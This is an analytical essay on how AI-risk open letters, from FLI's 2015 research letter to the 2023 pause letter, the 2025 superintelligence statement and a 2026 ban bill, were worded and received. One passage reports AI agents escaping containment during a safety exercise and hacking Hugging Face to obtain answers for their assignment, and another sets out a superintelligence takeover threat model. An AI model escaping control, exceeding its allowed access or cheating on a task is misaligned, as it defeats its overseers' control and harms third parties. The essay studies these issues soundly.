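In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published a four-paragraph open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter says that AI research is making steady progress, that ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable", and that researchers should learn how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It recommends more research on keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial" as they become more capable, so that they do what people want.

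The signatories ask only that researchers work on AI's benefit to society as well as on its power. At most, this would redirect some effort, and it would not restrict or delay any project. They take for granted that AI will become more capable, and they mention neither extinction nor regulation. Many of them were building the technology, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

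That December the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation, published a shortlist of ten candidates for the year's worst "innovation killers". ITIF (2015) put "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse first, and also listed opponents of genetically modified food and states that banned red light cameras. The public voted online, and on 19 January ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won its annual Luddite Award with 27% of the vote. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both signed the letter.

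ITIF's complaint against them was that alarm distracts people from AI's benefits and that panic could hold back progress by discouraging investment, not that they demanded a stop to AI. The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) quotes passages from the nomination report in which Atkinson asked what legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed humanity. He feared that funding would dry up, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". He evidently saw research on control as a rival to research on capability, and Sandberg expects even a friendly request to meet opposition in that situation.

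ITIF was predicting how frightened politicians would react, so it hadn't misheard the warnings, but it chose the wrong label. Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) reports that ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies". That definition is about what people want, but ITIF gave the award because of what the recipients' statements might lead to. The original machine-breakers don't fit the definition very well either. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* argues that they objected to who controlled the new machines and who profited, so they may have had more in common with people who want to redirect technology than with people who want to give it up.

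Atkinson said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite and called both pioneers, but he accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to Luddites. He hardly disagreed with the substance of the letter. In a remark to the news site CNET that ITIF reproduced, he conceded that it was "not inappropriate" to say that developers should make AI safely and responsibly, but added, "The problem is their tone scares people."

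The letter's tone is not frightening, though. Atkinson's example of bad tone was Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", made in a public interview in 2014, and Hawking had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race. ITIF had reason to care about those remarks, because legislators are more likely to hear them than to read a letter about research priorities. But this meant that the letter's careful wording could not protect its signers from being called Luddites.

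A second letter, published in July 2015, added to the confusion because in it Musk, Hawking and others did ask for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. ITIF nominated the campaign against "killer robots" separately, and International Business Times also distinguished the two letters. But *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016), an article in the Independent, described only the weapons letter. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the winners were given the prize for demanding a ban. Gizmodo defended the signatories, but it also made the January letter sound more drastic than it was by describing them as warning that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat.

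The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the research letter, replied to the nomination before the vote was over. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, wrote that the goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". An accident that reduced public confidence might slow the field more than any warning would. They also pointed out that funding was growing quickly. Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and investors had just pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, a new laboratory that Musk helped to found. They added that the bans on biological and chemical weapons had not stopped biology or chemistry from flourishing.

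Their best evidence is the money that went into AI. It can't prove that alarm scared nobody away, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that funding dried up. OpenAI's founders set it up partly out of worry about AI, and it later did as much as any company to speed AI up. Their appeal to reputation is weaker. They wrote that if Alan Turing, Bill Gates and Musk were Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. But Joy was a celebrated technologist too, and he did ask people to give technologies up, so a warning's content has to be judged from its text, not from who signed it.

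In *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*, Atkinson (2016) urged policymakers that June to avoid "retarding the progress of AI innovation", although the letter contained no request to slow AI progress.

The award shows that a request for research can be called Luddite, but not how often this happened. ITIF chose the shortlist, and nearly three quarters of the voters preferred another candidate. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity in February 2016, said that the prizes had attracted little attention. It called the label a dishonest way of limiting debate, and asked whether supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty were Luddites as well.

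### The request that safety researchers avoided

Russell and Tegmark denied any wish to slow AI down, and their denial reflected an attitude sincerely held at the time. Katja Grace, a researcher who had also signed the 2015 letter, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing it. She joked that they had been ready to spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. She acknowledged that she had seen only part of a large community.

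Grace used "slowing down" to include lowering the general speed of progress, halting some kinds of work until researchers could be confident of their safety, and redirecting effort from riskier work to other work. She noticed that colleagues did discuss "differential progress", and suspected that they winced at the plain words and considered a slowdown only under another name, though she added that this might be unfair. If she was even partly right, listeners who suspected that talk of redirecting concealed a wish for delay had some reason to.

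People gave mostly strategic reasons for not campaigning for a slowdown. They thought a slowdown in America might give less careful developers elsewhere the lead, and worldwide coordination looked hopeless. Many safety researchers had friends in AI companies, hoped those friends would take safety seriously, and felt that campaigning against their work would be a betrayal. Some thought safety research goes better when researchers have advanced systems to study.

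Grace used a simple game to answer the fear of a race. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit and the better-armed side takes ten from the other, so each side should build whatever its rival does. She then added a 50% chance that any building leads to a disaster costing each side ten. Building alone now loses one unit on average, while neither side loses anything if both hold back. If the rival builds, joining in loses six on average and abstaining loses ten. Each side should therefore copy the other, and restraint is stable as long as each expects it of the other. With these payoffs, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below that range both sides should race, and above it neither should build. Grace said the payoffs are made up, so the percentages can't be applied to real countries. But the game does show that "someone else will build it" doesn't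 settle whether to build.

Fear of the label was another reason. Grace quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who thought pushing for regulation to slow research would fail and make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". She thought that people who appreciated what technology had done for humanity found it painful to be even superficially on the Luddites' side. The phrase "slow down" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, but it could equally mean asking laboratories to agree on when to pause a release.

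She replied that choosing between technologies isn't Luddism. Someone who thinks an AI will probably destroy the world is no more a Luddite for leaving it out of their utopia than for refusing radioactive toothpaste. She listed valuable technologies that people had already held back out of caution, including human cloning and genetically modified food. One of her examples makes restraint look bad. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. The example still supports her narrower claim that slowing a technology is possible and has been done before.

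If critics called people Luddites for requesting research, avoiding the word "slow" had not protected them from the label. This weakens one argument for keeping quiet about a slowdown, since they were already getting part of the anti-technology reputation that silence was supposed to prevent. It also suggests that ITIF was reacting more to the size of the danger they described than to their request. Atkinson had no objection to the request, so making it clearer would not have satisfied him.

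But Byrnes was worried about AI researchers, and ITIF doesn't speak for them. Hassabis, LeCun and Huang all signed the mild letter, and it is hard to imagine them signing a call for a slowdown in 2015. The caution probably worked with that audience, but left the idea of a slowdown largely unexamined for years.

Musk, Russell and Tegmark all signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause, which ITIF could also cite as a sign of its foresight. But nothing in the 2015 text suggests that they already wanted a pause then. AI had become far more capable by 2023, and people who had once thought research would be enough could have changed their minds.

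## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and what did readers hear?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a much bigger request than the institute made in its mild research letter of 2015. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its newest model, in March 2023, the same month as the letter. The letter is far more specific than Joy's essay, and one sentence rejects a general stop to AI development. Several outlets still described it too broadly, as a call to pause AI development, but readers who doubted that the pause would end after six months could find support in the letter itself.

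### The request

The institute argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute agreed and said that point had come.

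The 2023 letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If laboratories did not arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Developers would also help policymakers create regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark AI-generated content, establish liability for harm and fund safety research.

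At the end of the letter's fourth paragraph, the institute wrote that its request "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever-larger models. Alongside this narrow pause, it asked researchers to refocus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. Under the proposed pause, a company could have kept selling GPT-4, improving it and building new products on it for the whole six months.

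| Question | What the letter specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | How to measure power |
| When does it start? | Immediately | How long governments should wait before stepping in |
| What ends it? | The passing of at least six months | What happens if the protocols are not ready |
| Who enforces it? | The laboratories, or else governments | How anyone would verify it, and how long a government moratorium would last |
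| What is the time for? | Safety protocols, safer existing systems and new regulation | Who would choose the independent experts |

The institute partly filled the first gap on 31 March, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It suggested a threshold based on the total computation in a training run and said the request affected only "a very small pool of actors".

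Taken literally, the pause might have changed very little. An early draft of the letter described GPT-5 as already in training, but OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5, and the final version doesn't mention the model. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi expected almost no effect on the pace of progress and valued the proposal mainly as a symbol and as groundwork for later cooperation.

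### Why six months might not have been the end

The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but it also set out a principle with no date. It said that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that the protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the laboratories had written some protocols by September but nobody was confident in them, the minimum period would have been over, but under the principle everyone would still have had to wait. The institute did not say whether the six months or the principle should take priority. In its FAQs it admitted that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", though it did not ask for a longer pause.

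The libertarian magazine Reason argued that this condition amounted to requiring nearly perfect foresight before AI development could go ahead. This is an exaggeration, since people can be confident that a risk is manageable without foreseeing everything. But Reason was arguing that nobody could meet the condition, not simply mistaking a six-month pause for a ban.

The institute's precedents did not help readers see the pause as temporary. The letter says that society has "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Few people would expect a pause on eugenics to end. The institute used a much better example in the FAQs, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, after which biologists went back to work under new rules.

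The letter also includes rhetorical questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Anyone who answers no will probably still answer no in six months. The final paragraph calls for a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the systems they already have. This hardly opposes technology, but the paragraph doesn't say when the next generation of systems should arrive.

### How outlets summarised it

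Eight headlines and summaries from the days around publication illustrate what reporters kept from the letter and what they dropped. They can't show how common each change was because they aren't a representative sample.

Some headlines were accurate. RTÉ's *Experts urge pause on training powerful AI systems* (2023) limited the pause to training and to powerful systems. TIME's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) was vaguer, but the summary under it correctly described a pause in training "new super-powerful systems". Fortune's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) went on to call the pause a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." "Ban" is a harsher word than the institute's, but the headline kept both the limit on scope and the time limit. Kahn also noted that the letter did not define power or explain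 how verification would work.

Other outlets broadened the request. DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023) omits the GPT-4 threshold from its headline, and its first sentence describes a call for AI developers to pause "their work" altogether. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, described "a six-month ban on artificial intelligence development", although its next paragraph gave the request correctly. Axios quoted the letter's sentence denying a general pause directly beneath the headline *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023), which announced one. WIRED's headline, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, named the wrong target, because the letter would have allowed ChatGPT, which was already on the market, to stay there.

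Only the BBC's headline made the pause sound longer than the letter requested. *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* gives no end date, and "halt" suggests one less strongly than "pause" does. The headline also doesn't specify which training would stop. The article gives both limits within a few lines.

None of the eight articles reported a demand for a permanent ban. They left out the threshold more often than the time limit, perhaps because "six months" fits easily into a headline and "more powerful than GPT-4" means little to most readers. The changes were mostly in headlines and opening sentences. Someone who read a whole article would usually have learned what the institute wanted, but many people see only the headline.

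Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted on the text, complained of "a lot of misunderstanding" and said some people thought the letter banned AI research. His complaint appears on a World Economic Forum video page, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*. The letter's central request concerned only training, but the page introduces the letter as calling for a pause "in the development of AI systems". Russell's own summary was also slightly broad, since he spoke of pausing the development *and release* of more powerful models.

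### What the signatories wanted

Readers who understood the letter could still be wrong about the people who signed it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mostly the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, and others answered in writing. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

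Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed expected one. Many still sympathised with the call, and Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". But some doubted that a pause was the right step. Of two computer scientists, Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong.

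They signed anyway because they all thought AI development was moving too fast, and hoped a famous letter would make someone pay attention. Reiner said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. One researcher, Joe Kwon, said he would be happy with the publicity even if the moratorium failed.

The letter's signatories preferred policies ranging from much less than it asked for to much more. Perilli wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data and methods, but did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. He favoured giving up powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

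Only about a quarter of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed, and those who did may have had unusual views, so the study can't show what proportion of the letter's more than 30,000 signatories wanted a pause. It does show that a signature was poor evidence of what the signer wanted. Most contributors didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. WIRED highlighted that finding in its headline about the study, "A Letter Prompted Talk of AI Doomsday. Many Who Signed Weren't Actually AI Doomers". Its first report on the letter had already quoted one such signatory, the computer scientist Peter Stone, who was not personally worried about existential dangers but wanted some experience with each model before companies raced to build the next.

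Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. Musk, the best-known signatory, said much the same, according to *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree'* (Mollman, 2023).

People often ask for more than they expect to get, and that isn't dishonest. But once the signatories say they never expected the pause, an already suspicious audience has more reason to wonder what they were really after. Some people thought Musk wanted to slow down his competitors. Tegmark told Reuters that this was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. By July, however, Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI. This makes the suspicion about him more plausible, but it isn't evidence about the motives of the professors who also signed.

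### Critics who heard a halt

Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer and founder of AI companies, at first described the request accurately. Kahn reported that Ng called "a 6 month moratorium on making A.I. progress beyond GPT-4" a terrible idea on Twitter. Ng argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them pause technologies they don't understand would set a terrible precedent. This was a fair objection, since the institute had named governments as the fallback.

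Ng and Yann LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, described the proposal more broadly as they discussed it online. Ng began by stating the threshold and period correctly. LeCun then called the proposal a delay in research and development, and said it smacked of "obscurantism". Later Ng spoke of a "blanket pause", and LeCun said the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. When someone in the audience asked what would justify a pause, LeCun answered that companies should withdraw a product that does real harm, but that this was no reason to ban all AI research, which the institute had not proposed doing.

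LeCun had signed the 2015 letter, so he was not against safety research. He opposed government regulation of research and development but accepted regulation of products. Yet he said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. By his own distinction, the pause would mostly have affected the kind of work that governments may sometimes restrict.

Most of their case did not depend on the broad description, though. Both thought that human-level AI was probably decades away, and Ng asked what good a six-month pause would do at the start of a fifty-year journey, so he evidently understood that the pause would be temporary. He also rejected the comparison with Asilomar, because dangerous germs can escape from a laboratory and he saw no realistic way for an AI to do so. These are disagreements about the danger. AI has since advanced much faster than a fifty-year timeline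 would suggest, which weakens the argument from timing but does not mean that they misheard the letter. Ng also supported more safety research, transparency and auditing, all of which the letter requested.

Another common objection was that foreign rivals would keep going. In a list of reasons people gave for ridiculing the letter, Fortune (2023) quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who saw "no way" that the Chinese or the Russians would stop if American companies did. The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up, but that reply works only if the pause ends on time. Petre's objection would be much stronger if the pause lasted for years, so the letter's vagueness about the end of the pause mattered a great deal.

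Some readers may also have confused the letter with a more extreme proposal. In the same week, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, called in TIME for a complete shutdown of AI scaling. Commentators discussed the two together, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who distinguished between them in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. But it was easy to forget that the letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. By July, Fortune (2023) reported, the British professional body BCS recalled the letter as a call for a "pause" on AI development, which it had considered unrealistic and helpful to bad actors.

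### Critics who heard hype

A different group of critics accused the institute of exaggerating what AI could do and distracting people from the harm it was already doing. They had not misheard a ban. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, stated the request correctly in the first sentence of AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They then matched each danger in the letter with a present one:

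- The institute feared floods of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about people trusting careless mistakes, and noted that the news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool.
- The institute asked whether people should automate away all jobs. They pointed to companies using artists' work without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
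- The institute feared losing control of civilisation. They feared hackers taking over AI assistants that have access to people's personal data.

Ng thought the pause would stop too much useful work. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that it would do nothing about harms from models that companies had already released. They also doubted that anyone could contain language models, because the knowledge of how to build them was widespread and some models could already run on a laptop. They wanted governments to treat AI as a matter of product safety and consumer protection. They used the phrase "broad moratoriums" only in their closing lines, and it does not fit the proposal they had described at the start.

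The institute had cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, by the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, as evidence of profound risks. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their reply, in which they agreed with several recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, published by DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded, calls for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. Mitchell also complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", which the letter did not define.

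Journalists covering this dispute broadened the request. The first sentence of Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* describes the signatories as demanding "an urgent pause in research", which the second sentence corrects. Fox Business wrote of "a pause on AI research". Bender pointed out, in a comment Kahn quotes, that the four researchers had warned against the "head-long rush to ever larger language models" two years before the institute did. She thought the dangers lay in concentrated power, oppression and damage to information and the environment, and had never been about AI that was too powerful. But a hurried reader of the news coverage might conclude that the four were defending AI research against people who wanted to end it.

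Clearer wording about scope or duration would have answered Mitchell's complaint about the threshold but few of the other objections. Models have become far more capable since 2023, which counts against the charge of hype. The objection that a pause on training leaves existing products untouched is as strong now as it was then.

### A warning with no request

Two months later, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work had helped make modern AI possible. Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune that many of the leading signatories had not signed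 the March letter.

The statement answers none of the five questions. "Mitigating" could mean funding more research, licensing developers or banning superintelligence. The organisers left out the details on purpose because, as quoted in Vice, they wanted to open up discussion and publicise how many experts took severe risks seriously. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

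With no specific action to discuss, critics wrote mostly about motives. A writer in Undark asked what action to "mitigate the risk of extinction" would look like, and said that AI companies would have an easier time if the public worried about remote dangers instead of surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. Another article in The Conversation pointed to commercial incentives to manufacture fear. An editorial in Nature argued that doomsday talk encourages investment, spurs nations to compete and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Ng's reply, *Existential Risk?*, questioned the danger rather than the remedy. He respected some of the signatories but did not see how AI could cause extinction.

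None of these critics heard this sentence as a call for a ban, even though it was vaguer than the pause letter, which suggests that vagueness alone doesn't cause that reaction. The most likely explanation is who signed it. Altman and Hassabis were building AI as fast as they could, so a call from them to give it up would have been strange, and critics looked for another reason why they would describe their own products as a threat to humanity. They would probably not have signed a request for a pause. The heads of the companies could sign this statement without changing anything they were doing, which made it easy to distrust.

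## Which warnings do call for a ban?

Some people who warn about AI do want governments to forbid it above a certain level of ability. In the week of the 2023 pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and others called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would enact one. These calls also give people some reason to suspect that milder requests lead toward a ban, since the Future of Life Institute published the 2015 research letter, the pause letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition.

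### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think a slower pace would fail

Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for a training run. They would lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient, which addresses Finke's point that a fixed cap would not stop progress. Yudkowsky also wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

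Yudkowsky gave the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. The book starts from how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals by hand, and the system may end up pursuing something they never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would take resources that people need to live, and would win any conflict over them.

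Their case against merely slowing down depends mostly on the further claim that developers get only one try. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but eventually they have to rely on those methods with a system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them. Nobody knows how capable a system must be to pose this threat, so developers who slow down would still reach that point without knowing it, just later. They think redirecting would fail too, because the protection is so far off. Yudkowsky suggested in TIME that making superintelligence safe could take thirty years. If the danger arrives in five, having the protection two or three years sooner hardly helps.

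But if developers can learn from failures that are serious but not fatal, a slower pace would help a lot by giving them more time to learn between failures. Both sides can draw on an incident in July 2026, when, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents did something nobody wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but people survived and could study what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the agents were too weak for the failure to be fatal, and that methods that contain them may not contain stronger ones. They may be right, but nobody can test this safely, so the dispute is hard to settle.

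Even Yudkowsky and Soares do not quite say that superintelligence should never be built. Their book's title leaves out a condition: the warning applies to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. They propose a ban because getting beyond those techniques and that understanding would be so hard, and they hope that people will use the time to make human beings more intelligent, so that someone can eventually solve the problem. The ban would cover much more than superintelligence itself. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more efficient AI techniques should be illegal. That research is one answer to a question Joy had left open, which was what kinds of knowledge people should stop pursuing.

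### A prohibition with two release conditions

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much shorter and milder. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted until there is both broad consensus among scientists that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, they welcome AI tools that could bring health and prosperity, and nothing in the statement would stop a company from selling or improving those tools.

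Supporters of restrictions can overstate what a warning calls for as much as its opponents do. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an American bill, quotes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement, then immediately describes a ban on building new AI data centres. Neither text proposes such a ban, and a data centre can also run ordinary products, which neither text would restrict.

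The statement specifies what it would prohibit and what would end the prohibition, but its signatories did not say who would enforce it or decide whether a consensus exists. A survey of researchers might measure the first condition and a referendum or opinion poll the second, but the results would depend heavily on who was asked. A panel of AI company employees might reach a consensus years before a panel of their critics.

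People often shorten the two conditions to "until proven safe", which overstates the first and leaves out the second. The first requires only a broad scientific consensus, which is less than a proof. Scientists broadly agree that many vaccines are safe without having proved it as a mathematician would, and a few dissenters don't prevent that agreement. The second requires public support, so the prohibition would remain if every expert agreed that a superintelligence would be harmless but most people still did not want one.

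### Does "until proven safe" mean "never"?

The best argument that requiring scientists to agree superintelligence is safe amounts to a ban is about testing. Regulators routinely approve new drugs, even though companies must first show that they are safe, because companies can try a drug on a few volunteers before selling it to millions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first failure could kill everyone, superintelligence has no equivalent of the small trial. Scientists would have to agree that it was safe before it existed, and many would sensibly refuse.

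Supporters of the prohibition can answer that scientists can learn about superintelligence before it is built by testing weaker systems, finding out how a model arrives at its decisions, and checking whether safety methods keep working as models improve. Nobody can say today how long this would take, but a demanding condition may still be possible to meet. The signatories asked for a consensus that superintelligence will be built safely, not for a guarantee that nothing can go wrong.

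Supporters of the prohibition can also reply that anyone who predicts scientists will never agree that superintelligence is safe must think either that it won't be safe or that it will be safe and scientists will fail to recognise it. The first belief is a reason to keep the prohibition, so only the second counts against it. The second needs evidence, such as the temporary moratoria Matthew Barnett cited in 2023, which had stayed in place after the reasons for them were gone.

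This reply works well against people who want superintelligence only if it is safe, but not against people who would accept some danger. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today is an expected loss of 80 million lives. About 60 million people die every year from all causes. Someone who believed that superintelligence would prevent most of those deaths could prefer a 1% gamble now to a two-year wait, even if the wait removed the danger entirely. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out everyone who would be born later, which is a major omission in an argument about extinction. But a person who argues this way has understood the release condition and thinks it is too strict.

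The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised another difficulty when he asked, "Pause to do what?" If nobody does anything useful during a pause, the reason for it will be as strong at the end as it was at the start, and the pause will tend to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is human enhancement, though that might take a generation. The 2023 letter had several answers, such as writing safety protocols. The 2025 statement has none, although its first condition implies that somebody will do research that could lead scientists to agree. Another possible answer is that a pause gives governments time to negotiate, whatever researchers do. Patel's question is much less of a problem for people who want a permanent ban, since they don't need the time for anything.

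### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that legislators in Britain also had a bill against superintelligence. The American bill has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

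The Sanders-Casar bill combines a pause with a ban, as its sponsors said from the start. The 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promises to "permanently ban" superintelligence and to "temporarily pause" advanced AI development. The bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a provision that got less attention but could have the largest immediate effect.

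| Restriction | What it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Ban on superintelligence | Systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | (empty) |
| Ban on precursor traits | Systems with any one of six listed traits | (empty) |

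*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the threshold and the end of the pause. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so this pause would cover models somewhat weaker than GPT-4, while the 2023 letter exempted GPT-4 itself. The pause would end once a department was staffed. That condition is unusually easy to check, but meeting it would be little evidence that AI had become safer. A president who disliked the department could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, though he would presumably dislike the pause even more. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and superintelligence would stay forbidden.

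The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, were less consistent about what superintelligence is. In the press release they described systems that "surpass human intelligence". Their summary from the same day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a machine that only matched human performance across those tasks would be illegal. By 23 September the definition was considerably narrower and required a system to beat human performance. People who read only the first summary could have missed the change.

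The sponsors also argued that they were holding AI companies to their own promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its safeguards, and Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models in such a case. These promises support the pause well, but neither company had promised never to build superintelligence.

### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

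In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that the proposed ban covers systems already in use. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed "precursors", defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify the system's own functions.

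Schlangen's best evidence comes from the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. He adds that the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. One might dispute whether a doubling is "great", but he points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

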